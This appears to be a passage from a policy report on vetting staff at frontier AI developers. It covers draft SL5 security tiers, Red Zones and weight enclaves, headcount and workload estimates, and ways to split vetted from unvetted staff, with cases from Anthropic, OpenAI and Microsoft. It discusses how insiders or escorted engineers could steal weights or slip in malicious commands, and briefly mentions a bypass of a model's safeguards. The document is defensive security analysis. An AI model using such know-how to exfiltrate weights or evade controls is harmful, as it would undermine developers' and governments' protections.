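- Weight Enclaves are smaller isolated systems inside that network, and only they have direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen there.
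- Red Zones are the physical areas that hold all of the network's equipment and every place from which someone can use it. They have sealed walls, double-door entrances that admit people in a controlled way, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.
- Black Zones are areas with no network path to protected information. They can be in the same building as a Red Zone.

Each Weight Enclave must be at a single site, and a hardware limit on outgoing data would make copying the weights over the network impractically slow. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media. This greatly reduces the number of people who need to handle weights. A researcher can write code and plan experiments on the wider network, then send tested and signed code into an enclave without entering it.

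### The five staff tiers

The draft assigns every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to covered models and to the systems that protect them. The company reviews the level every year and whenever the job changes significantly. The draft describes only the roles at the top and bottom of the scale and leaves the rest to a companion document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025.

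| Tier | Roles | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Staff with basic corporate access | Private SF-86 disclosure form | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Left to the framework | Same form | Same as SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 | Between 13 and 18 months |
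| SenL-3 | Left to the framework | Same form | Closer than SenL-2 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-4 | Left to the framework | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Closer than SenL-3 | Also accepts two-person control and gives notice of travel | Between 13 and 18 months |
| SenL-5 | Weight custodians | Form and interviews | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts limits on later jobs | Every 13 months |

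The obligations suggest who might belong in SenL-4. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The other could therefore be someone in SenL-4, where staff formally accept two-person control. That person would have had the same kinds of interviews as the custodian but face less monitoring. The lighter monitoring is acceptable if the custodian is honest, but a foreign intelligence service that had already recruited a custodian would look for its second recruit among the less-monitored staff.

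The rescreening interval differs surprisingly little between tiers. A custodian of the most valuable models would be rescreened only five months sooner than an office worker. RAND's six-month interval for people with access to model weights is stricter, so a developer that wanted to satisfy both documents would have to follow RAND's. At higher tiers, the draft increases monitoring between screenings much more than it shortens the intervals, and the monitoring probably matters more.

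### A government partnership or a private system

The standard also has a web edition, dated March 2026 and updated on 4 June (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About*). In a working copy of that edition, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* offers two ways to vet staff at the highest tiers, both still in development.

Under a formal partnership, the government would use its existing powers to investigate people and decide whether they are trustworthy. The task force thinks this would give the strongest assurance, but the government would have to agree and Congress might have to pass a new law. A developer could instead run the SenL system on its own. The task force says the developer would still benefit greatly if the government shared information with it.

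A developer could vet people in the lower tiers itself and ask the government to investigate only those in SenL-5. This would use scarce investigators where they could add the most. SenL-5 would need a careful definition, because every unnecessary position in that tier would mean another government investigation.

The partnership could also lengthen the time between full checks. Government rules would replace the 13-month interval, and US rules for sensitive federal positions allow up to five years between reinvestigations. Continuous vetting would catch some problems between checks, but the developer would still need its own monitoring, because government records won't show that a custodian has started copying unusual files at night.

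Neither option yet has an adequate way to vet foreign staff. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include how to provide equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens and people at overseas offices. A partnership that copied the citizenship rules for US clearances would exclude foreign researchers. A SenL system could assess them individually, but with less evidence about their lives abroad.

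### Why a researcher may need a custodian's clearance

Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL-5 as the tier for people in "compartmented weight custodian roles", but their draft lets only SenL-5 holders enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, explicitly including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, must have a SenL-5 holder with them at all times, and the company must log what they do.

Anywhere that someone can use the isolated network is in a Red Zone. A researcher who designs experiments there therefore needs either the same clearance as a weight custodian or a permanent escort, even if they never enter a Weight Enclave. This would also apply in a city office hundreds of miles from the nearest copy of the weights.

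A hypothetical developer at WSL3 allows 170 people to reach its weights, the most that RAND's limits permit. It then adopts the SL5 draft, and only 30 people still work with the weights, while 400 researchers use the wider network. The group that needs the deepest vetting grows from 170 to 430, even though far fewer people can reach the weights. That total doesn't include the guards and technicians who enter the same rooms.

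The rule probably comes from the government standards that the draft adapts. Red Zones are based on ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for highly sensitive intelligence material. The SL5 Task Force replaced the directive's government security clearances with SenL-5, and its *ICD 705* keeps that substitution in the web edition. Many people can hold the same government clearance, with need-to-know limiting what each of them sees, but SenL-5 is a custodian role that combines permission to enter the room with responsibility for its most valuable contents.

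The rule could be intentional. Someone alone in a Red Zone could attach a device to the network, photograph a screen or learn an unpublished training method, which the draft aims to protect. A developer that valued its research as much as its weights would have good reason to vet everyone in the zone to the same depth. But the name and description of SenL-5 suggest a much smaller group.

The web edition makes the intention harder to judge. Its screening page requires people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves to be vetted in proportion to that access, and doesn't mention Red Zones. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, in the same working copy, still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to Red Zones. The task force may be narrowing the rule one page at a time. Thiergart and colleagues leave unusual cases to the companion framework, so an exception for researchers may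 exist there. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the AI safety research programme MATS, lists work on the next version of the standard, which would be a good opportunity to make the wording consistent.

### Escorts, room tiers or fewer people

A developer could deal with the problem in at least three ways. The table shows each one applied separately to the invented company, which has 30 custodians and 400 researchers.

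| Approach | People who need SenL-5 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone who enters | 430 | Researchers need a custodian's clearance to sit at a desk |
| Escort the researchers | 80 | 50 people do nothing but watch their colleagues |
| Create a separate tier for rooms | 30 | The 400 researchers still need some vetting, and the weights need their own rooms |
| Move 250 researchers off the network | 180 | Those researchers lose access to protected models and methods |

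The escort figure is based on the researchers working in 25 rooms, 16 to a room, with two SenL-5 escorts in each. Two escorts is the safe assumption because the draft also requires two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times. The real number would be higher because escorts take holidays and some researchers work at night.

Escorting researchers every day would be a poor use of people. An escort can stop someone from plugging in a device but is unlikely to notice one malicious line in an experiment. The escorts would also be 50 more people with unescorted access to Red Zones, whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. Escorts make much more sense for a supplier who visits for an afternoon.

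A separate tier for rooms would let researchers enter the parts of a Red Zone where people write code, but not the parts that contain a Weight Enclave. Governments already grade their premises similarly. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, most security areas require a badge, but only "Limited" and stricter areas require a clearance for unescorted access (Sandia National Laboratories, 2023). New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, says it is standard practice to match clearances to sensitive areas and to record escorted visitors.

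The underlying NIST control would allow this too. It lets an organisation restrict unescorted entry to people with a clearance, a formal authorisation, a need for access or another permission it defines. Thiergart and colleagues chose a SenL-5 clearance. They could instead define a permission for research rooms and keep SenL-5 for people who enter the enclaves.

A lighter check for researchers works only if they are physically separated from the weights. The task force hasn't decided whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If a locked rack were enough, a researcher with access to the room could stand next to the machines that hold the weights, which would make a lighter check hard to justify. A separate room would solve this problem, and a separate building would also protect against someone who got through an internal door.

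Putting fewer people on the network is the simplest approach, and some of this should happen anyway. The network has no outside connections, so it can't serve customers, and most product staff would have no reason to use it. Researchers who work only on older or less capable models could work in a Black Zone if they didn't need protected methods. If AI systems take over more of the experiments, even fewer people may need a desk in a Red Zone. But a developer that moved people out only to avoid vetting them could separate researchers who need to work together.

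The best arrangement is probably a separate vetting tier for people with access to the rooms, after the developer has moved out everyone who doesn't need the network. SenL-5 would then cover the 30 people who handle the weights and the administrators who could bypass the controls on the weights. Visitors would have escorts.

How thoroughly to vet researchers depends on what the developer is trying to protect. If it is worried only about weight theft, the enclaves and output limits would provide most of the protection, and the employer's own checks should be enough for people who work outside the enclaves. If a single training method on the network would give a rival state a major advantage, the researchers who can see it should get the same government vetting as the weight custodians. Under the draft, a developer can already choose different building requirements depending on whether it wants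 to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research. The same choice should determine who needs SenL-5.

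## How many people would be vetted?

In an illustrative model of an invented frontier developer with 5,000 employees and 1,000 contractors, government vetting could cover from about 220 to 2,500 people, depending on the rule. The model's inputs are assumptions. The proposals described earlier define which groups would be vetted but don't give numbers. The closest published figures are RAND's limit of 170 people with access to weights and Aschenbrenner's guess that dozens of people at a developer need the key details of a breakthrough. Neither is an estimate of how many people a government would vet.

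### How large the developers are

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The number is fairly reliable because Anthropic gave it to the US securities regulator when it registered to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI's size is less certain. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000. It would have to hire about 12 people a day to reach that size by the end of the year, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. But *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart last updated on 16 July, still put the total at roughly 4,500. Either the chart repeated an old figure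 or OpenAI was hiring much more slowly than planned.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are harder to compare with these two, because each is part of a much larger company whose staff mostly do other work. For them, a count of the people with access to frontier models and research would be more useful than a total head count.

### Four rules for one company

The table applies four increasingly broad vetting rules to an invented company with 5,000 employees, a number between the latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

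| Rule | Whom it covers | People vetted | Share of all 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 people who use the weights directly, 150 administrators, 60 security staff | 220 | 4% |
| Middle | The narrow group, 15 leaders and 200 contractors | 435 | 7% |
| Broad | The middle group and 900 researchers | 1,235 | 21% |
| Whole-network | Everyone who works in rooms connected to the protected research network | 2,500 | 42% |

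The whole-network rule follows Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard, which requires the highest staff tier for anyone who enters those rooms without an escort. The model assumes that 1,265 people, such as software engineers, guards and technicians, work there in addition to the broad group.

Just Security's strictest tier would resemble the narrow rule if it also covered Americans. Aschenbrenner's plan to clear all research staff is closer to the broad rule. Gekker and colleagues' description could cover even more people than the whole-network rule, because it includes anyone who handles proprietary code.

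The first three totals are smaller than the sum of their groups because some people belong to more than one. In the narrow group, 30 people appear on two lists:

$$40 + 150 + 60 - 30 = 220$$

Similarly, 100 of the 900 researchers are already in the middle group, so the broad rule adds only 800 people. A company that added up all six groups would get 1,365 and ask the government to investigate 130 people twice. It should merge the lists by name and give each person the deepest check that any of their roles requires. Merging also counts anyone on three lists only once, while a simple subtraction would still count them twice.

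Only 40 people use the weights directly, so at least 60 of the 100 researchers in the middle group must be there for another reason. If most of them are administrators, the company should ask why so many researchers need administrator access. Removing that access wouldn't shrink the broad group, because they would still be researchers, but it would limit the harm each of them could do.

### From head count to yearly workload

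The first round is only the start, because the company will hire, lose and promote people. Suppose the vetted group grows by 30 percent a year, the company replaces 15 percent of its members a year, and everyone gets a new check every 13 months. That interval is the one Thiergart and colleagues set for their highest tier. For a group of $N$ people, the yearly number of checks is roughly:

$$N \times \left(0.30 + 0.15 + \frac{12}{13}\right)$$

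| | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Whole-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 220 | 435 | 1,235 | 2,500 |
| New cases a year | 99 | 196 | 556 | 1,125 |
| Rescreenings a year | 203 | 402 | 1,140 | 2,308 |
| All checks a year | 302 | 598 | 1,696 | 3,433 |
| First round at five such developers | 1,100 | 2,175 | 6,175 | 12,500 |
| All checks a year at five such developers | 1,510 | 2,990 | 8,480 | 17,165 |

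The rescreening figures are a little too high because some people will leave before their next check is due. But the model leaves out the rescreening that the draft standard calls for when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raises a concern.

Multiplying by five also counts some contractors more than once. Under the middle rule, 1,000 of the 2,175 people at five developers are contractors. If each contractor served two of the developers, there would be only 500 contractors, and the first round would fall to 1,675 people. A shared government list would avoid investigating the same person twice, but five separate company schemes probably would not.

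About two-thirds of the yearly checks are repeats, so the total depends heavily on the rescreening interval. Under federal continuous vetting, people fill in a new questionnaire only every five years, according to Walsh and colleagues. With a five-year interval, the broad rule would produce 247 repeat checks a year instead of 1,140, and the total would fall from 1,696 to 803. The government could keep its five-year interval and leave the 13-month checks to the employer, which sees the person at work every day.

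Growth of 30 percent looks low compared with the developers' recent growth. Anthropic's workforce grew at an annualized rate of about 170 percent between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If the broad group grew that fast, there would be almost 2,300 new cases in a year instead of 556. But a vetted group should grow more slowly than the company as a whole. OpenAI's planned hires, for instance, included product and sales staff, and expanding a sales team doesn't require giving more people access to encryption keys.

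The assumption about replacements matters less. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* reports that the head of a firm that tracks private companies' shares told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic. Now that the company has gone public, some employees may resign once they can sell more of their shares. The tracking firm's data suggest that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees hold shares worth more than $1 million, and IBTimes UK reports that limits on selling them will ease in stages. If the company had to replace 30 percent of the broad group a year instead of 15 percent, new cases would rise from 556 to 741.

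### Which assumption changes the total most?

For the broad rule, the number of researchers matters far more than anything else. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 220 | 435 | 1,235 |
| Restricted interfaces cut direct weight users from 40 to 10 | 190 | 405 | 1,235 |
| The company finds it has 300 administrators, not 150 | 370 | 585 | 1,385 |
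| Ten new escorts supervise 150 of the 200 contractors | 220 | 295 | 1,095 |
| Compartments leave 120 researchers who need vetting | 220 | 435 | 555 |

Restricted interfaces don't change the broad total because, under the model's assumptions, the 30 people who lose direct access are researchers, who are counted whether or not they have it. The interfaces would still make theft harder, so a company shouldn't judge them by how many people it has to vet.

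The number of administrators is the biggest uncertainty for the narrow rule. If there were 150 more than first counted, and none of them were on another list, the group would grow by two-thirds. An undercount like this is realistic, given that the National Security Agency lost count of its own privileged users. A developer could also reduce the number of administrators by automating maintenance and withdrawing permissions that people no longer use. Halving the original 150 would reduce the narrow total to 145 if none of those removed were on another list.

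Under the middle rule, using escorts reduces the number of people vetted more than any other measure. The company could escort 150 contractors instead of vetting them, but it would have to vet the ten escorts, so the net reduction is 140 people. The remaining 50 contractors are mainly cloud engineers who work on the servers remotely, so a physical escort would not help. If half the contractors worked remotely, the company could escort only 100 of them, and the net reduction would fall to about 90.

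Compartments remove 680 people from the broad total, more than the other changes in the table combined. The figure of 120 comes from the earlier example in which one of nine research methods was critical. The total includes all 120 on the assumption that none is already on another list. If 100 of them were, the total would fall further, to 455.

The reduction depends on the research as well as on how the company organises it. In the earlier variant with 300 researchers in two compartments, the broad group could be as large as 735, and it would return to 1,235 if every method were critical. A developer can't know which of these figures applies until it decides which methods are valuable enough to protect from a foreign government.

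Restricted interfaces, escorts and compartments would together cut the broad group from 1,235 people to 385. That is fewer than the middle rule covers without these measures, even though the 385 include the 120 researchers with the most sensitive knowledge.

Vetting a smaller group also means that fewer innocent people lose their jobs or their access. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that 1 person in 1,000 works for a foreign intelligence service, that vetting catches half of these agents, and that the government wrongly refuses 1 percent of everyone else. In a group of 1,235, it would refuse about 12 innocent people and catch about 0.6 agents on average, a ratio of about 20 to 1. Under the narrow rule, the ratio would be the same, but the government would refuse only about two innocent people, and any agent it caught would probably have had more dangerous access.

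### Are investigators or waiting times the tighter limit?

Under most of these rules, delays to individual hires would be a bigger constraint than the total number of investigations, because five developers would add few people to a very large federal system.

Walsh and colleagues report that the government now enrols all its employees, contractors and members of the armed services in continuous vetting, millions of people in all. Assuming a deliberately low total of three million, the broad group at five developers would add about 0.2 percent, and the whole-network group about 0.4 percent. Not everyone in continuous vetting holds a security clearance, so a current official count of clearance holders would give a closer comparison. But the broad group would exceed 1 percent of clearance holders only if there were fewer than about 617,500 of them.

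The comparison is less reassuring for investigations, because many federal checks are much simpler than the interview-based investigations that people with access to weights would need. DCSA conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations, so most of the AI cases would probably go there. If the agency could conduct, say, 100,000 in-depth investigations a year, a first round of 6,175 would take up about 6 percent of its capacity, and a round of 12,500 would take up 12.5 percent. The larger round could cause serious problems, especially if Congress set a short deadline.

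To vet everyone in the broad group within the SL5 Task Force's six-month target, investigators would initially have to complete about 47 cases a week at each company, compared with about 11 new cases a week afterwards. The government could spread the work out by starting with the 220 people in the narrow group, who could do the most damage.

At $4,460 per investigation, the first round of vetting under the broad rule would cost about $5.5 million, which a developer could easily afford. By comparison, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, puts Anthropic's personnel expenses at $3.152 billion.

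The work lost while people wait is a larger burden. The number of people waiting at any time is roughly the number of new cases a year multiplied by the length of the wait in years. With 556 new cases a year, a three-month wait would leave 139 people waiting at one company, a six-month wait 278, and a one-year wait 556. If none of them could work until the investigation ended, the company would lose 278 person-years of work each year with a six-month wait. If they could do 70 percent of their job on less sensitive systems, it would lose about 83.

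A company that grew as fast as OpenAI planned to would have an even longer queue. At 12 hires a day, it would take on about 2,200 people during a six-month wait. If a fifth of them needed vetting, about 440 would be waiting at once.

The averages also don't show how badly a delay could affect one team. A company might not notice that three of its 150 administrators were still waiting, but it could hardly run a project if the only specialist in a particular kind of chip couldn't enter the room. The people the company most needs could also wait the longest. Walsh and colleagues explain that decisions about sensitive positions may take longer because the government has more information to verify. A researcher who has lived in three countries would give it even more to check.

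Temporary eligibility can shorten the wait if an agency is willing to grant it. Thiergart and colleagues would also allow provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate for the missing check. An administrator, for example, could work only with a vetted colleague who approves each command. This arrangement would work poorly for someone who has to hold an encryption key alone.

The small number of AI cases makes a priority queue practical. If DCSA completed a million cases of all kinds a year, 2,780 new cases from five developers under the broad rule would be about one day's work. Moving them to the front would delay other applicants very little, although other industries might ask for the same treatment. A priority queue wouldn't do much to shorten the wait for foreign records or for replies from an applicant's former colleagues.

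A developer could also vet some people before it needs them. Under the narrow rule, with 99 new cases a year and a six-month wait, about 50 people would be waiting at any time. The company could choose 50 current employees who might later become administrators or weight users, and have the government investigate them in advance. They would get no extra access until they moved into the new role. The vetted group would grow from 220 to about 270, but the company could fill many sensitive vacancies immediately. This wouldn't work for outside specialists, because federal vetting normally starts only after a conditional job offer.

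## Can a developer be split into vetted and unvetted staff?

A frontier developer can divide its staff into vetted and unvetted groups if each group can do complete pieces of work and the groups need to share little with each other. The division is easiest for model weights, which few people need to handle, and hardest for research ideas, which researchers normally share every day.

### Three places to draw the line

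A company can divide its staff by project, by computer system or by legal entity, and it can combine these.

| Split | What crosses the boundary | Who should approve it | Work while vetting is pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| By project | Summaries, shared code, people who change teams | The project leader and someone outside the project | Other projects, or parts of this one that reveal little |
| By system | Signed code going in, results and model outputs coming out | A vetted reviewer who understands the work | Smaller or older models on the ordinary network |
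| By legal entity | Licensed models and code, paid services, staff on loan | Officers of both companies, under a written agreement | A job at the unvetted company |

In a split by project, only approved people can see a project's code and documents or attend its meetings, but everyone may work in the same building. Suppose 40 people are developing a secret training method and need faster software for loading data. They can ask the infrastructure team for it without explaining why. If the software keeps crashing, the infrastructure team will want the error logs, which might reveal the size and structure of the new model. The project leader wants the problem fixed quickly, so someone else should also have to approve sharing the logs.

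This kind of split is cheap and quick to set up. But it depends on people not talking to their colleagues, and it doesn't restrict administrators who can open every project's files.

A split by system puts the protected work on an isolated network, as in the draft SL5 standard. An unvetted researcher could still contribute:

1. She writes an experiment and tries it on a small model on the ordinary network.
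2. A vetted engineer reviews the code, tests it and signs it.
3. The code runs on the protected model.
4. An automatic filter releases results in agreed formats, such as test scores.
5. A vetted reviewer checks anything else before she receives it.

The filter can protect weights well. A training curve with 10,000 points, at four bytes each, takes up 40 kilobytes. Even if the company released 1,000 curves a day and a thief filled all of them with stolen weights, the thief would need almost seven years to take a tenth of a one-terabyte model. But a single genuine curve could give away a research secret by showing that an idea works.

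Model outputs are harder to filter than scores because a model can produce almost anything. Just Security notes that an internal model can generate export-controlled information on demand, and advises developers to log the model's inputs and outputs.

In a split by legal entity, the vetted staff work for a separate company with its own premises and computers. The British defence firm BAE Systems does classified American work through a US subsidiary, under an agreement that limits the parent's access. An AI developer could similarly give a subsidiary a copy of a finished model to adapt for classified use. This would protect the government's data, but the parent's unvetted staff would still have the original weights.

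To protect those, the developer would have to move its frontier training into the vetted company and leave its products in the other. The two companies would constantly exchange bug reports and new model versions. If they shared an IT department, its administrators might be able to access both companies' systems. A separate company makes sense for classified contracts, but for commercial research it would probably add a lot of paperwork to a split based on which systems staff can access.

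### OpenAI's "read in" rule

In 2025 OpenAI allowed only people it had formally "read in" to access or discuss some projects. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this rule, known as "information tenting", separated even senior staff from one another, and that OpenAI had offline areas for sensitive research. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* adds that OpenAI restricted where staff could discuss sensitive work and blocked outside connections from its computers unless someone approved them. OpenAI therefore divided access by project and, in part, by system. Both articles draw on the Financial Times, and neither mentions a government investigation of the people OpenAI admitted to these projects.

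City AM reports that the rule frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no figures. OpenAI still had GPT-5.6 ready to launch by June 2026, so the delay can't have been severe. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have finished sooner without the rule.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an end to the practice. But if most of its code was in one shared repository, as the investigation carried by NDTV claimed, the practice had a large gap, because an engineer kept out of a project's meetings could still search its code. A split by project requires separate repositories, which OpenAI said it used for much of its most sensitive work.

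### A split by citizenship, with 90 minutes' notice

A Commerce Department order divided Anthropic's staff by citizenship in June 2026. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The White House gave executives less than 90 minutes to remove the models, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays The New York Times.

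Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* notes that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals. They could still work with the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't say whether its American employees could keep using the two restricted models internally.

Published accounts describe confusion inside the company but don't measure any loss of research. NDTV reports that management's explanation changed several times and that many workers still didn't know the reason for the order nearly a week later. Some workers asked about customers and whether the government wanted the company to exist, so the order would have caused turmoil even if it had exempted staff.

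The direct loss was probably modest. The restrictions lasted 12 weekdays. If 300 foreign employees had each lost a third of their output, the loss would have been 1,200 working days, or about five person-years. A permanent order would have been far worse. Semafor argued that the same rule at other developers could make building frontier models unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them.

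Even deciding whom the order covered could be hard. Anthropic described it as applying to "any foreign national", while Just Security used "foreign person", a term that excludes permanent residents under US export rules. A French researcher with a green card would lose access under Anthropic's wording but keep it under the export rules. A company with 90 minutes to comply would have good reason to cut off everyone it was unsure about.

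A developer that split its staff would also have to find every indirect way for unvetted staff to reach the models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that foreign employees might reach a controlled model through internal tools or AI agents that send it requests automatically. At a developer, a foreign engineer might submit code to an automatic reviewer without knowing which model it runs on. Any split, by citizenship or otherwise, needs tools that check who is making a request and switch to a permitted model where necessary.

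The order also did little about the problem that seems to have prompted it. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which an American could use as easily as a foreigner. On 26 June the government let the company release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls. By then, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on release standards, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments concerned staff vetting.

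Foreign researchers still have reason to worry. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Why Microsoft's escorts gave weak protection

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. They had no clearances, so they couldn't work on the systems directly. An engineer described a task and supplied the commands, and a cleared American, known as a digital escort, entered them.

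Many escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience, and some earned barely more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers not to be doing anything malicious but couldn't really tell whether they were.

A clearance is evidence that an escort is loyal, but the danger in this arrangement was that a loyal escort could enter harmful commands without knowing it. Two-person control works only if both people understand what they are approving, and someone who can't read a 300-line script can't tell whether it only repairs a server or also opens a way in for an intruder. Even if it did both, the system would record that a trusted American had entered every line.

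Suppose a skilled escort catches 60 percent of malicious scripts and an unskilled one catches 5 percent. If an engineer tries three malicious scripts, the skilled escort has about a 94 percent chance of catching at least one, and the unskilled escort about 14 percent. These rates are invented, and a clever attacker would do better against both escorts. But with a gap like this, hiring more unskilled escorts would be a poor solution.

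Microsoft said within days that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August announced an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed the systems. A defence law that President Trump signed in December 2025 bars people in China and several other countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems. These measures addressed the engineers' location, but an escort who can't read code offers equally weak protection against a disloyal engineer in the United States.

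An AI developer that uses remote engineers should pair them with escorts of similar skill and test each command first on a copy of the system without the real weights. For routine maintenance, it could allow only commands that its own engineers have already checked. A skilled escort could often do the work herself, so escorting is best for rare jobs that need an outside specialist.

### Slower research and unequal careers

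A split slows research whenever someone has to wait for a result to cross the boundary. If a researcher needs three working days for each round of an experiment, she can complete about 83 rounds in a year of 250 working days. A two-day security review after each round would reduce that to 50, a 40% cut. If AI agents ran each round in a day, the same review would cut the number of rounds by two-thirds.

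Releasing routine results automatically would remove most of this delay. If only one round in ten needed the two-day review, she could still complete about 78.

The effect on careers is harder to fix. Vetted researchers would run the largest experiments and probably get more of the credit, while colleagues still waiting for a decision might work on older models. A company could keep good research jobs open to unvetted staff and tell managers to ignore vetting status in promotions. Neither step would help much if all the most interesting work required vetting.

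Foreign-born staff may also have more to fear from the investigation itself. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). An employee who believes this will hesitate to give the same government a list of her relatives and foreign bank accounts. A vetting law should forbid officials from using her vetting file against her in an ordinary visa decision, except for evidence of serious crime.

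Official records show 219 approved H-1B workers (foreigners on a temporary visa for skilled jobs) at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This is a poor estimate of how many of its employees are foreign, because it excludes permanent residents and people on other visas, and some of the 219 may have left.

These people have other options. Just Security cites a survey in which 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions, and notes that China also recruits leading researchers who have no ties to the country. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing called talent "one of our most important advantages" and warned that immigration restrictions could make it harder to hire and keep people. Companies that want easier visas have an interest in emphasising this risk, but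 they would also be harmed by it if they are right.

Excluded employees might sue for discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, with an exception for jobs that a federal statute or executive order makes subject to security requirements. The Immigration and Nationality Act restricts hiring and firing based on citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A developer that decided on its own to exclude foreigners would therefore probably have a weaker defence than one following an order.

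City AM links OpenAI's 2025 restrictions to wider concern about xenophobia in technology companies, where many technical staff are of Asian descent. It doesn't report that OpenAI excluded anyone from a project out of xenophobia, but a company that lets project leaders decide who joins should check whether they reject some groups more often than others.

### Individual vetting and provisional access

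The best reply to these objections is to offer everyone in a sensitive role the same individual vetting, whatever their nationality. The substantive-contacts review in US arms-export rules is a useful model because nationality alone doesn't bar access to certain technical data there. American staff should face the same questions, because foreign intelligence services can recruit them too.

Individual vetting won't solve every case. Just Security explains that exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. If a Chinese researcher's job involves controlled technology, the company must keep her from working with that technology until the government grants a licence. For material under the arms-export rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences. Just Security would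 therefore exclude some Chinese staff from tests meant to draw weapons-related information out of a model, but would not generally bar them from using models.

Where the law allows it, provisional access through a restricted interface can make waiting for vetting much less disruptive, especially if a vetted colleague runs anything the interface doesn't support. The access should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Otherwise the company might leave a researcher with provisional access for years because nobody wants to interrupt her work.

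### Safety researchers and whistleblowers

A split could stop safety researchers from examining what they need. Someone checking whether a model has hidden dangerous abilities may need the training data, a version without safeguards and the records of earlier tests. If the team that built the model decides who may enter the project, it can exclude a critic or give her a summary that leaves out the worst result. The team could do this without bad intent, because it thinks the result is unimportant.

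Outside testers can lose access too. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had named the UK's AI Security Institute among the groups that helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. There may be good reason to warn American organisations before sharing a model that can find flaws in their software, but every week of delay gives skilled testers less time to find problems before release.

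A split could also make whistleblowing harder. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't entitle them to enter a restricted project to look for those dangers. An employee who does have access may keep quiet if she thinks her manager could have her vetting withdrawn.

Developers could reserve places for vetted safety researchers in every restricted project and prevent the project leader from removing them. If there were ten projects with two places each, having 20 researchers who each see one project would be safer than having two who see all ten. The researchers should be able to take concerns, with the original evidence, to named officials who have passed the same vetting. If a researcher loses access after making a complaint, a reviewer outside the company should decide whether the security reason given is genuine.

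These reserved places would slightly increase the chance of a leak. That risk is reasonable because without them, nobody independent of the project could check its leaders' claims about the model.

### How to tell whether a split is working

| A split holds if | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Protected files stay on the vetted side | Searches find copies in shared code, chat channels or laptops |
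| Reviewers understand requests and have time to refuse them | Reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds |
| Unvetted staff can finish their work | Temporary exceptions become permanent, or staff pass results to each other privately |
| Admission depends on the role and on individual vetting | Foreign-born staff wait longer or resign more often than others with similar jobs |
| Safety staff can examine original evidence | They rely on summaries by the team they are reviewing |

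Some of these signs are ambiguous. A high approval rate might mean that reviewers are careless, or that researchers have learned what they may request. The company can find out which by submitting harmless requests that break the rules. If reviewers approve eight out of 20, they need more time, better training or fewer requests to review.

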